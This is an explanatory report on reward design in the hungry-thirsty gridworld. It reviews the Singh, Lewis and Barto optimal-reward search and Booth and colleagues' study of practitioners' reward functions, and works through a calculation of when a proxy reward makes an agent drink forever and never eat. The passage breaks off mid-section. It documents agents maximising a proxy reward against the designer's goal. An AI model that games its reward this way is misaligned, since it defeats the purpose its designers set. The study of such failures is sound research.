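# The gap between a stated goal and a hand-written reward function: the hungry-thirsty gridworld

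## The gridworld, its goal and what the agent maximises

The hungry-thirsty gridworld is a small simulated environment for studying reward design in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The learning program, or agent, moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its designer wants it to eat as often as possible, but it cannot eat while it is thirsty. The designer conveys this goal through a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in.

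Some reward functions that look reasonable produce an agent that walks to the water and drinks until the run ends, without ever eating. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports one such function from a participant in a study of 30 reinforcement learning practitioners. The participant chose 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for being both. The best state has the highest reward, but the agent collects the most reward over time by staying at the water indefinitely, so even an agent that learned perfectly would do this.

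The environment comes from an earlier paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which introduced it to illustrate a theory of how evolution might shape the rewards that drive animals. A version of the same failure occurred there. Some of the reward functions tested there kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the best one did, but made that state so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough.

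### The rules

In the version Booth and colleagues used, the agent occupies one cell of a 4×4 or 6×6 grid. Food sits in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, which makes twelve possible layouts. Walls block some moves between cells, making some trips longer. On the small grid, food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layouts and 9 in the hardest; on the large grid, they are 5 to 16 steps apart. A run lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent takes one of six actions: move in one of the four compass directions, eat, or drink.

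The agent is hungry on every step unless it ate on the step before. If it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step, and then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Eating succeeds only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty.

The agent therefore cannot just stay at the food. After a drink, it has about ten steps on average before it becomes thirsty again, and it has to spend some of them walking. It completes a 3-step walk without becoming thirsty about 73% of the time (0.9³), a 9-step walk about 39% of the time, and a 16-step walk less than 20% of the time. A second drink straight after the first gains nothing, because the chance of becoming thirsty is the same on every step, however much the agent has drunk. A good agent therefore drinks when thirsty, walks to the food, eats there until it is thirsty again, and returns to the water.

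The 2009 original had the same rules for hunger and thirst, but other differences affect how far its numbers apply to the later version. It was a continuing task, with one lifetime of 75,000 steps instead of separate 200-step runs. It used only the 6×6 grid, and moves sometimes failed, leaving the agent where it was.

### State, policy and return

Reinforcement learning models a task like this one as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. Here the state consists of the agent's cell, whether it is hungry, and whether it is thirsty. For a fixed layout, the 4×4 grid has 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 states and the 6×6 grid has 144. The state does not include the number of steps left in the run, so the agent cannot learn to behave differently near the end.

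A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Singh and colleagues drew one of their learned policies as arrows on two maps of the grid. The arrows between food and water lead to the water on the map for a hungry and thirsty agent, and to the food on the map for an agent that is only hungry.

On every step the agent receives a reward, the number that the reward function attaches to what has just happened. The agent does not maximise these numbers one at a time. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards weighted down:

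G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. Food in the gridworld may be nine steps away. A reward delayed by nine steps keeps 91% of its weight with γ = 0.99, 13% with γ = 0.8 and about 0.2% with γ = 0.5. Booth and colleagues ran experiments with all three values.

In principle γ is part of the task, because it sets how much future rewards count, but people often tune it to make training work better. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual reason, which is that agents built on neural networks tend to perform far more stably with a γ below 1, even when the objective involves no discounting.

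Much of the work on this gridworld uses an algorithm called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each pair of state and action, which on the 4×4 grid means 64 × 6 = 384 entries. Each entry estimates the return the agent would get by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes an action, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′, it adjusts the entry:

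Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence; at α = 0.05 it moves a twentieth of the way. Reward earned at the food first raises the estimates there. Over many visits, the term with γ carries a discounted share of that reward back to the neighbouring cells and then to the cells beyond, until the agent can get from the water to the food by following the highest entries in the table. The agent has to experiment to find the food, so on a small fraction ε of steps it acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest entry (the "ε-greedy" rule). Q-learning needs no map of the grid or knowledge of the rules. Given enough experience under suitable conditions, its table converges to the correct values and the resulting policy is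 optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return.

Optimal here means optimal for the reward function the agent was given. The algorithm contains no other standard.

### The true metric and the reward vector

To tell whether an agent has done what its designer wanted, one needs a measure that stands apart from the reward. The true metric, M, is the number of time steps on which the agent is not hungry. For a 200-step run,

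M = Σ 1(not hungry at step t), for t = 1 to 200,

where 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. Singh and colleagues counted the same thing over a whole lifetime under the name of fitness, and were careful to keep it distinct from the reward function that drives learning. An agent that only drinks scores zero.

The reward functions in these studies depend on hunger and thirst alone and ignore the agent's position. That leaves four cases, so four numbers specify the whole function. Booth and colleagues write them as a vector [a, b, c, d]:

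| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The participant's function from the opening is [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] in this notation. Case c, thirsty but not hungry, arises when the agent eats and becomes thirsty on the same step, since an agent that is already thirsty cannot eat.

The true metric can itself take this form, and a short count shows why. Over a run, let n_a, n_b, n_c and n_d be the number of steps the agent spends in each of the four cases. The plain, undiscounted sum of rewards is then

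a·n_a + b·n_b + c·n_c + d·n_d.

Cases c and d are exactly those in which the agent is not hungry, so M = n_c + n_d. Setting a = b = 0 and c = d = 1 makes the sum equal M for every possible run. The vector [0, 0, 1, 1] is therefore the true metric written as a reward function. This is not possible in every domain because, as Booth and colleagues point out, some performance metrics have no equivalent reward function that depends only on the current step.

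A designer could use [0, 0, 1, 1] as the reward function, but most do not, largely because an agent may learn slowly when reward comes only from meals. A small reward for not being thirsty can speed up learning. The vector the designer writes instead is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true metric and is all that the agent tries to maximise.

Some proxies are harmless. A reward function is valid if its optimal policy scores as well on the true metric, M, as the policy that is optimal for M. Its values can be very different from [0, 0, 1, 1], as long as the best behaviour under them brings in as many meals. To test validity, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, an algorithm that computes a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the environment. They computed one policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] with γ = 0.99 and another for the reward function under test with the γ its designer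 had chosen. They ran each policy for 100 episodes with the same random seed and compared the average values of M.

Because the test fixes the positions of food and water, a reward function can pass in one layout and fail in another. The vector [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], from a different participant, passes when food and water lie in adjacent corners. When they lie as far apart as possible, its optimal policy leaves the agent permanently hungry and not thirsty. Booth and colleagues say that a function "encodes the task" only if it passes in all twelve layouts.

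Validity concerns only the optimal policy, not whether a particular algorithm will find that policy in the training time available. The reward function [0, 0, 1, 1] is valid by definition but can still be a poor one to learn from.

### Goal, metric and return

People tend to conflate three things when they talk about "the objective": the goal in words, which here is to eat as often as possible; the metric M, which measures success at that goal; and the return, which the agent maximises. In most real tasks, the metric can fail to match the goal, and the return can fail to match the metric.

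The link between goal and metric is often the weaker one. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for getting from a task description to a reward function, and much of it deals with this link. The designer first asks why each stated objective matters until only fundamental ones remain, and then looks for measurable quantities to stand for them. In the paper's driving examples, a sensor can't measure passenger discomfort directly, so the designer settles for a satisfaction score. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Both are plausible measures, but either could be high without a collision, as when a car brakes hard to avoid one.

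In the gridworld, the goal and the metric agree by construction. Each successful meal produces exactly one step without hunger, and nothing else does, so counting those steps amounts to counting meals. Booth and colleagues list this large simplification among the limits of their study, since in many settings the true metric is itself hard to write down. It also makes the experiment clean, because if the agent ends up at the water, the cause can't be a vague goal or a bad measurement.

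Even with correct rewards, the metric M and the return can disagree. M is a plain sum over 200 steps, while the return is a discounted sum that in principle has no end. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), which used the same gridworld and metric, describes the task as an infinite process that the experimenter cuts off at step 200. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) calls the resulting loss the metric gap. It is the best possible policy's score on the performance metric, minus the score on that metric of the policy that is optimal for the discounted return.

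In one example, an agent has 12 steps to collect a small reward and a large one. With a high discount factor (γ), the optimal policy takes a longer route to the large reward first, and time runs out before the agent can reach the small one. With a low discount factor, the agent picks up the small reward on the way and gets both. The high discount factor does better in another task, where the agent must accept a small loss now for a large gain later. The rewards are correct in both tasks, but no single value of γ is safe for every task.

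This problem mostly doesn't arise in the hungry-thirsty gridworld as long as the reward vector is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Eating is then the only source of reward. Extra drinking gives no extra protection against thirst, so waiting at the water only delays the next meal, which never raises the discounted return or M. The two sums differ in size, but the same trips back and forth between food and water raise both.

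Once b is above zero, that agreement is no longer guaranteed. The agent can collect reward at the water, step after step, without eating. To earn the reward for a meal, it must first walk to the food, and thirst may interrupt the walk. Whether the trip still earns more reward than staying at the water depends on the four entries of the reward vector and γ, which the designer chooses, and on the distance to the food, which the layout sets.

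## Why rewarding drinking can help an agent learn to eat

An agent with the reward vector [0, 0, 1, 1] learns slowly because all its rewards are zero until it has eaten once. Researchers call such a reward sparse, because almost every step returns the same number whatever the agent does. A dense reward varies from step to step, which gives the agent something to learn from early on.

A Q-learning agent starts on the 6×6 grid with values close to zero throughout its table. Until it eats, every step brings a reward of zero, so each update replaces one value near zero with another, and the table remains useless as a guide to food or water. To eat for the first time, a thirsty agent has to wander to the water, happen to pick "drink" out of six actions, wander to the food before it becomes thirsty again, and happen to pick "eat". If it takes 50 steps to reach the food, the chance that it is still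 free of thirst is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Even after the first meal, the value of eating has to spread back through the table as far as the water before drinking shows any advantage.

A reward for not being thirsty shortens this process. The agent receives this reward the first time it drinks, and after a few visits it heads for the water whenever it is thirsty. It then spends far more of its time able to eat, so it finds its first meals sooner.

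Developers face the same problem when they train language models to search for information over many steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) reports that rewards for the final answer alone are often too sparse for long searches, and that some developers also reward individual steps.

### The optimal reward framework

Singh and colleagues wanted to explain why animals find many things rewarding that are not reproduction, such as food, play and exploration. Presumably ancestors with those rewards left more offspring. To make this idea precise, the framework needs four ingredients: a learning agent A, a set R of candidate reward functions, a probability distribution P over environments, and a fitness function F that gives a score to the complete history h of an agent's life. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement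 Learning*, wrote the definition of the optimal reward function r* as:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)]

The expectation E averages over environments drawn from P and over the histories that agent A produces when it learns in them with reward r. The optimal reward function is the one that leads this agent to the highest average fitness. In the gridworld, fitness is the true metric M, counted over a lifetime.

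This standard differs from validity, which concerns only the optimal policy. It counts every step from the first, including those the agent spends wandering without food. The definition also depends on the agent, so a different learning algorithm may have a different optimal reward. If R includes a reward function that rewards fitness directly, r* can't do worse than that function, because r* is the best function in R. Whether r* does better has to be tested by experiment.

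### The search through 3,240 reward vectors

To score one reward vector, Singh and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Fix the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε.
2. Draw an environment at random by placing food and water in two of the four corners.
3. Fill the agent's table with random values between −0.001 and 0.001.
4. Let the agent learn by Q-learning with γ = 0.99 for a lifetime of 75,000 steps, and count the steps on which it is not hungry.
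5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of environments and average the counts.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for other combinations of α and ε, and keep the highest average.

They did this for 3,240 vectors with entries between −1 and 1. Because of the last step, each vector was scored using the learning settings that suited it best, so a low score is unlikely to be due to a badly chosen learning rate.

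They then compared three types of reward:

| Type | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fitness-based | [0, 0, y, y], with y above zero | Very poor |
| Fitness-based | [x, x, y, y] | Better, but many other vectors beat the best of these |
| Unrestricted | [a, b, c, d] | Best vector: [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] |

The gap between the best vector and the best fitness-based one is unlikely to be luck. Picking the best of 3,240 candidates favours lucky runs, but the paper reports p < 10⁻⁵ for its comparisons between types, and multiplying that by 3,240 to correct for the selection still gives a value below 0.04.

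The simple type performs poorly even though [0, 0, 1, 1] is the true metric itself. Singh and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because the type cannot include negative rewards. Suppose the reward for being hungry is −0.05 and α is 0.1. The first time the agent tries an action, its entry drops to about −0.005, below the entries for all untried actions, so the next time the agent is in that state it picks something new. The initial values near zero are "optimistic" compared with the rewards the agent receives, so it explores systematically. With rewards of zero, the entries barely change, and the agent can repeat the same few moves for a long time.

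This effect is unrelated to the goal. In a task that never ends, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy the same. The vector [−0.05, −0.05, 1, 1] is 1.05 times [0, 0, 1, 1], minus 0.05. An agent with unlimited experience would eventually behave the same way under both, but an agent with 75,000 steps may not.

Negative rewards for hunger do not fully explain the result, because the ordinary fitness-based vectors could include them too and still performed worse. The vectors that did better also gave different rewards for being thirsty and not being thirsty. Singh and colleagues measured this difference by the thirst penalty, b minus a, which is how much less reward a hungry agent gets when it is thirsty than when it is not. For each value of the penalty, they plotted the highest fitness achieved by any vector with that value. Every vector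 that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty.

The peak is narrow and lies at 0.04, the penalty in the best vector. That is small next to the reward for a meal. Under the best vector a meal earns 0.5, or 1.0 on the one occasion in ten when the agent becomes thirsty as it eats, which averages 0.55, or about 14 times the thirst penalty. (It is odd that the thirsty case earns more. The analysis leaves out the cases where the agent is not hungry, because they are so infrequent, so the difference may mean little.)

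Outside this narrow range, fitness fell below what the agent could achieve with a reward that ignored thirst. The plot shows the best vector at each penalty, so a poor choice of the other entries can't explain the drop. Singh and colleagues also measured how much time the agents spent free of thirst, and the agent with the best vector was in the middle of the range. The agents that stayed free of thirst far longer were the ones already mentioned, which did not eat often enough.

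This is the first recorded case in this gridworld of a reward for drinking hindering the goal it was meant to support. The paper reports what agents did while learning but does not compute the optimal policy for each vector, so some of the failures may come from agents that had not finished learning.

### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In their 2010 follow-up, Singh and colleagues argue that an agent can score higher on the true metric when trained on a different reward because the agent is limited. A simple fitness-based reward would be enough, they write, if the agent had a long enough life, a stationary environment and an algorithm that converges. Real agents have short lives, and their total fitness depends more on how fast they learn than on what they would eventually learn. Singh and colleagues cite a parallel argument about human preferences by the economists Larry Samuelson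 and Jeroen Swinkels. A creature that fully understood the causes at work in its world would do best by caring only about its number of descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex.

The follow-up does not repeat the hungry-thirsty experiment, but one of its two experiments uses the same grid, with two boxes in the corners in place of food and water. A closed box holds food, and the agent can eat only in the step after opening it. In one condition, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function made opening a box slightly rewarding, so the agent practised opening boxes while they were empty and began eating as soon as food appeared. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time without stopping to eat, which is similar to the failure at the water.

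In the other, more extreme experiment, an agent looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it eats the worm, a new one appears in a different corridor, and the agent cannot see it from a distance. The agent plans with a learned model that cannot represent where it has already looked. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1.1 worms on average, while one that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward function, which put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things the agent had not done recently, the agent ate 408.7. Rewarding only eating, the true metric, led to worse results than moving at random because the agent kept expecting food where it had found it before.

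If the agent's limits explain why an altered reward helps, the advantage should vanish as those limits are lifted. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, using a version of the worm task where the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, the agent acted at random and the reward made no difference. With eight or more steps, the agent could plan a path to the worm from anywhere, and rewarding only the designer's goal was already optimal. Between those extremes, an altered reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. This is good evidence for the explanation, though it comes from a tiny world in which the experimenters could set the limit themselves. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) point out in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* that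 every practical agent is limited in computation, data or the way it represents the world, so the condition is easy to meet in practice.

However, searching through 3,240 reward vectors takes 243 million steps, even with one lifetime and one pair of learning settings per vector, and a designer could have used those steps to train a single agent for longer. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore distinguish the weak claim that a better reward than the designer's own objective exists from the strong claim that looking for it is worth the computing time. They found support for the strong claim in small foraging worlds and in the board game Othello, using agents that adjusted their own reward function as they went along.

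### Later searches in the same gridworld

The 2009 search was limited to a fixed list of values. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming, which breeds small programs over many generations and keeps the ones that score well. Each program computed a reward from the agent's hunger and thirst. The best of them beat the best vector from the 2009 search, and a version that also received the agent's position did slightly better still. Adding up to four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little. The full journal paper, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, lists three kinds of problem where such searches should be most useful: varied environments, environments that change, and short lifetimes.

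Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, started from a random reward function and improved it by calculating how a small change in each reward would alter fitness. This search had its own sparse-reward problem. Under a random reward function the agent rarely eats in a reasonable time, and a lifetime without a meal gives no indication of how to change the reward. After such lifetimes, they made small random adjustments to the reward function. After more than 100 rounds, which took minutes, the learned function came close to the best reward vector from 2009.

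Their experiment is also some evidence against rewarding drinking. One of the comparison functions gave 1.0 for eating and −0.1 for everything else, with no thirst penalty, and the learned function performed nearly as well as that one too, but not better. The agent used a different learning algorithm and exploration rule, so the advantage of a thirst penalty may depend a good deal on the learner.

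More recently, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, trained neural-network agents on a 5×5 version in which the environment rewarded only eating. Their method gives eating and drinking each a weight, and keeps adjusting the weights so that learning from them changes the policy in the same direction as learning from the environment's reward would. It learned to give drinking as much weight as eating, and it outperformed four alternatives, including training on the environment's reward alone.

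Equal weights are less risky than they look next to a thirst penalty of 0.04, because Wang and colleagues rewarded the act of drinking, while the 2009 vectors rewarded the state of not being thirsty. The weights also changed during training. If the agent had begun to linger at the water, the comparison with the environment's reward should have lowered the weight on drinking again, which can't happen with a fixed vector.

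The framework is still in use in 2026, mostly outside this gridworld. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, searched 312,130 reward functions in each of two small worlds with food to test whether an added "pain" signal helps an agent learn. The signal generally helped. In the world where the food moved, the best agent with a model of chronic pain spent about 4,215 of 5,000 steps at the food, against 3,814 for a comparable agent with a model of normal pain. Yet its cumulative reward was negative throughout its life, while the other agent's stayed positive. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) applies the same kind of search to a reward function with twelve adjustable numbers.

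Other researchers now have language models write the candidate reward functions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) states the problem almost as the 2009 definition does, as a search for the reward that maximises the trained agent's fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a review of this work, notes that every such search still needs a way to judge whether behaviour has improved.

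### One function for the goal and the lesson

Bratman and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward. Evaluation judges how well the agent has done, and guidance steers what it learns. Designers usually use one function for both, but the 2009 search judged agents by fitness and used reward only for guidance. The search could therefore choose the vector [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] for how well it taught the agent, and discard any vector that taught the agent to linger at the water.

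A designer who writes a reward function by hand usually has no such filter. The standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto therefore advises using reward to convey "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Barto also co-wrote the 2009 and 2010 papers, whose best reward functions break this rule. Singh and colleagues address this conflict and conclude that the advice is still sound for anyone adding knowledge to a reward by intuition. Some reward functions that include the "how" do work well, but finding them took an extensive search.

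The advice is hard to follow in the gridworld because rewarding only eating can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. The designer therefore adds a reward for not being thirsty as a hint, but the reward vector doesn't distinguish the hint from the goal. The agent adds both into the same return, and continues to do so after it has learned where the food is and no longer needs the hint. Some kinds of hint provably leave the optimal policy unchanged, but a flat reward for not being thirsty can change it. If that reward is too large, further training will only make the agent better at staying by the water.

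## When the agent stops eating: a worked calculation

Whether a reward for not being thirsty keeps the agent away from the food depends on the reward vector, the distance between food and water, and the discount factor. The gridworld is simple enough to work this out by hand. The calculation below is new to this report and uses only the rules of the environment.

The calculation compares two policies. An agent that *stays* goes to the water and then drinks on every step. An agent that *travels* drinks once, walks D steps to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, and walks back to drink again. If it becomes thirsty on the way to the food, it turns back immediately, because it can't eat while thirsty.

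No other policy earns more in the long run than the better of these two, as long as the reward vector assigns thirst no more reward than its absence, and eating no less than going hungry. Eating three meals and then going back early, for example, is no improvement, because the chance of becoming thirsty is the same on every step, so if the third meal was worth having, the fourth is too.

The calculation assumes that a drink always leaves the agent not thirsty, and that the 10% risk begins on the next step. Niekum describes the rule this way, and Booth and colleagues gave their participants much the same description. The calculation also uses long-run averages, which only approximate a single run because a real run starts at a random place and stops at step 200, perhaps halfway through a trip.

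### Counting the steps in a trip

A travelling agent repeats the same cycle of drinking, walking out, perhaps eating, and walking home. Let x = 0.9^D, the chance that it completes the walk to the food without becoming thirsty. The expected length of a cycle has four parts:

1. The drink takes 1 step.
2. The agent always takes the first step outwards. It takes the second only if it is still not thirsty, which has probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81, and so on up to step D. These add up to 10(1 − x) steps on average.
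3. The agent has to retrace every outward step, whether it turned round early or reached the food. The walk home therefore also averages 10(1 − x) steps.
4. With probability x the agent arrives able to eat. It then eats until thirst strikes, which takes ten meals on average, so a cycle contains 10x meals.

The total is 1 + 20(1 − x) + 10x = 21 − 10x steps.

Applying a reward vector [a, b, c, d] requires counting how many of these steps fall into each of the four cases. The agent is hungry and thirsty on every step of the walk home, and also on the outward step when it becomes thirsty, if that happens. It is hungry but not thirsty after the drink and on all other outward steps. In an average visit, the agent eats ten meals and becomes thirsty only during the last.

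| Case | Reward | Expected steps per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | a | 11(1 − x) |
| Hungry, not thirsty | b | 10 − 9x |
| Thirsty, not hungry | c | x |
| Neither | d | 9x |

The cycles are independent and follow the same odds, so the long-run number of meals per step is the expected number of meals per cycle divided by the expected cycle length, or 10x/(21 − 10x). The table below applies this formula to the shortest and longest distances that Booth and colleagues report for each grid.

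| Steps to the food, D | Chance of arriving able to eat, x | Average cycle, in steps | Meals per step | Meals in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (small grid, shortest) | 0.73 | 13.7 | 0.53 | 106 |
| 5 (large grid, shortest) | 0.59 | 15.1 | 0.39 | 78 |
| 9 (small grid, longest) | 0.39 | 17.1 | 0.23 | 45 |
| 16 (large grid, longest) | 0.19 | 19.1 | 0.10 | 19 |

Distance matters a lot even before we consider rewards. When the food is 16 steps from the water, four trips in five fail, and the agent spends nearly half its time walking back to the water thirsty. An agent that stays at the water never eats, so travelling is always better by the true metric.

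(The figure of 9 for the small grid can't be exactly right for opposite corners, because every route between opposite corners of a 4×4 grid has an even number of moves. Using 8 or 10 instead changes none of the verdicts below.)

One published number is available for comparison. Muslimani and colleagues computed the optimal policy for a layout with food and water in adjacent corners of the small grid, 3 cells apart, and report an average of about 96 meals in 200 steps. The estimate of 106 is about a tenth higher. Starting the run at the water, as they did, lowers the estimate by only a meal or two. Chance may explain some of the remaining difference, since their average comes from 13 random seeds.

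Another possible explanation is the order of events within a step. In the calculation, the agent finishes its meal on the step when it becomes thirsty. If the simulator applies thirst first, that meal fails, which removes one meal in ten and lowers the estimate to 96. This is a guess about the software, but it shows roughly how much a small change in the rules could affect the results.

### When travelling earns more

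An agent that stays earns b on every step. Over the length of one cycle that comes to (21 − 10x)b. An agent that travels earns

11(1 − x)a + (10 − 9x)b + xc + 9xd

in the same time. Travelling therefore has the higher average reward when the second quantity exceeds the first. Subtracting (10 − 9x)b from both sides leaves

11(1 − x)a + xc + 9xd > (11 − x)b.

The meaning is easier to see after some regrouping. Let m = 0.1c + 0.9d, the average reward for a meal. The condition becomes

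10x(m − b) > 11(1 − x)(b − a).

The left side is the expected number of meals in a cycle, multiplied by how much the reward for a meal exceeds the reward for a step at the water. The right side is the expected number of steps spent hungry and thirsty, multiplied by the thirst penalty, b − a. The agent travels if the left side is larger.

If a meal earns more than a step at the water, one can also divide and get a rule of thumb:

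(b − a)/(m − b) < 10x/(11(1 − x)).

The left side, the penalty ratio, is the thirst penalty divided by the extra reward for a meal. It depends only on the reward vector, while the right side depends only on the map. Adding a constant to all four rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the penalty ratio unchanged, as it should.

If a meal earns no more than a step at the water, the agent has no reason to leave the water, however close the food is. Booth and colleagues removed such cases from their large experiments by excluding every vector in which b was at least as large as both c and d, which left 5,196 to test. This filter removes only the most obvious failures, and the next example passes it.

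### One vector on two maps

The vector [−1, 0, 1, 1] gives the agent a point for every step on which it is not hungry, takes a point away when it is both hungry and thirsty, and gives nothing when it is hungry but not thirsty. Unlike the participants' vectors from the first section, it gives no reward for standing at the water. It differs from the true metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], only in the first entry.

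With food 3 steps away, the reward function works as intended, because the agent maximises its reward by travelling, which also gets it the most meals. Over 200 steps, an agent that travels eats about 106.3 times and is both hungry and thirsty on about 43.5 steps, for an undiscounted return of about +63. An agent that stays put gets a return of 0.

At 9 steps, the travelling agent still eats about 45 times, but now it spends about 79 steps hungry and thirsty. Its return is about −33. Staying still returns 0, so the agent gets a higher return by never eating again.

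With this vector, the condition reduces to 21x > 11, or x > 0.524. It holds at 6 steps, where x is 0.531, but fails at 7, where x is 0.478. Adding one cell to the route changes the result, even though the rules of the environment and the designer's goal stay the same.

The penalty outweighs the reward for eating because most trips fail. At 9 steps, about 61% of trips end before the agent reaches the food, and the agent loses at least two points on each of these without eating. On a successful trip, it earns an average of ten points at the food and loses nine on the way home. That net gain of one point is far too small to offset the losses from failed trips.

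The problem with these numbers comes from how often each case occurs when the agent tries to eat, which the reward vector doesn't capture. A designer who looks at the four cases one at a time would miss it, because the order seems right. Eating is good, being hungry and thirsty is bad, and being only hungry is in between.

### Comparing the calculation with reported cases

Booth and colleagues tested the vector [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], written by one of their expert participants, and found it valid for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones. By the calculation, travelling averages 0.62 per step at a distance of 3, against 0.5 for staying. At a distance of 9, travelling averages 0.39, so staying earns more. Both results match the findings of Booth and colleagues, which did not assume that only two policies matter.

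The same method gives, for any vector, the longest trip at which travelling still has the higher average reward:

| Reward vector | Where it comes from | Thirst penalty, b − a | Extra reward for a meal, m − b | Penalty ratio | Longest trip at which the agent travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] | Best vector in the 2009 search | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 24 steps |
| [−1, 0, 1, 1] | Example above | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6 steps |
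| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | Expert participant | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 5 steps |
| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | Expert participant | 1.3 | 0.565 | 2.3 | 3 steps |

The longest trip in the large grid is 16 steps. Under the vector that Singh and colleagues found by search, the optimal policy would still make trips well beyond that length, though their search did not test for this.

The last row is the vector from the opening of the first section, under which even a perfect learner would drink indefinitely. The calculation agrees by a wide margin for trips of 5 steps or more, but at 3 steps travelling comes out slightly ahead, at 0.32 per step against 0.30.

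This is too close to count as a real disagreement. If thirst comes before the meal within a step, as in the possible explanation for the figure of 96, travelling falls to 0.28 and staying is better at 3 steps as well. The same change shortens the longest trip by one step for every vector in the table. The verdicts for the other expert's vector at 3 and 9 steps don't change, and neither does the general pattern, but the distance at which an agent gives up on food is only reliable to within a step or so.

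### How large a thirst penalty is safe

A designer will usually want to know how strongly the reward can encourage drinking before the agent stops eating. If a meal earns 1 and the designer punishes thirst, with the vector [−p, 0, 1, 1], the largest safe value of p is 10x/(11(1 − x)). If the designer instead rewards the absence of thirst, with the vector [0, p, 1, 1], the thirst penalty is still p, but the limit is lower, at 10x/(11 − x).

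| Steps to the food | Largest safe penalty when punishing thirst, [−p, 0, 1, 1] | Largest safe penalty when rewarding its absence, [0, p, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The two forms differ because a reward for not being thirsty makes thirst relatively worse and also raises the reward the agent can earn at the water, so a meal adds less. With [0, 0.8, 1, 1], for example, a meal is worth only 0.2 more than another drink, and the agent stays at the water even when food is 3 steps away. With [−0.8, 0, 1, 1], which has the same thirst penalty, it travels up to 7 steps for food.

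On a longer route the limit shrinks by roughly a tenth for each extra step, so any positive thirst penalty, however small, is unsafe on some map. A vector with no thirst penalty, where a = b and a meal earns more than either, is safe at any distance. A negative penalty makes thirst the better of the two hungry states, so on a long enough route the agent would do best by never drinking, which means it could never eat either.

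The designer therefore has to know something about the map before choosing a penalty, but the positions of food and water change each time a new agent starts training. A penalty of 1 would look fine to a designer who happened to get adjacent corners on every attempt. To be safe in every layout, the designer has to choose a penalty for the longest trip. On the small grid, the limit for that trip is about a quarter of the limit for the shortest one.

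### Discounting alone can reverse the result

The calculation so far ignores the discount factor, γ. That is reasonable when γ is close to 1, but a lower value can make the agent stay at the water under a vector that would otherwise be safe.

With rewards of [0, 0.05, 1, 1] and food 9 steps away, the reward for not being thirsty is 0.05, well below the limit of 0.37. Without discounting, the agent earns about 0.25 per step by travelling and 0.05 by staying, so travelling is much better, and it remains better as γ approaches 1.

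With discounting, we only need to compare one trip with staying at the water for the same length of time, because every trip starts with the agent at the water and not thirsty. If the trip earns more discounted reward, the agent should take the trip every time it is in that situation. If the trip earns less, the agent should never leave.

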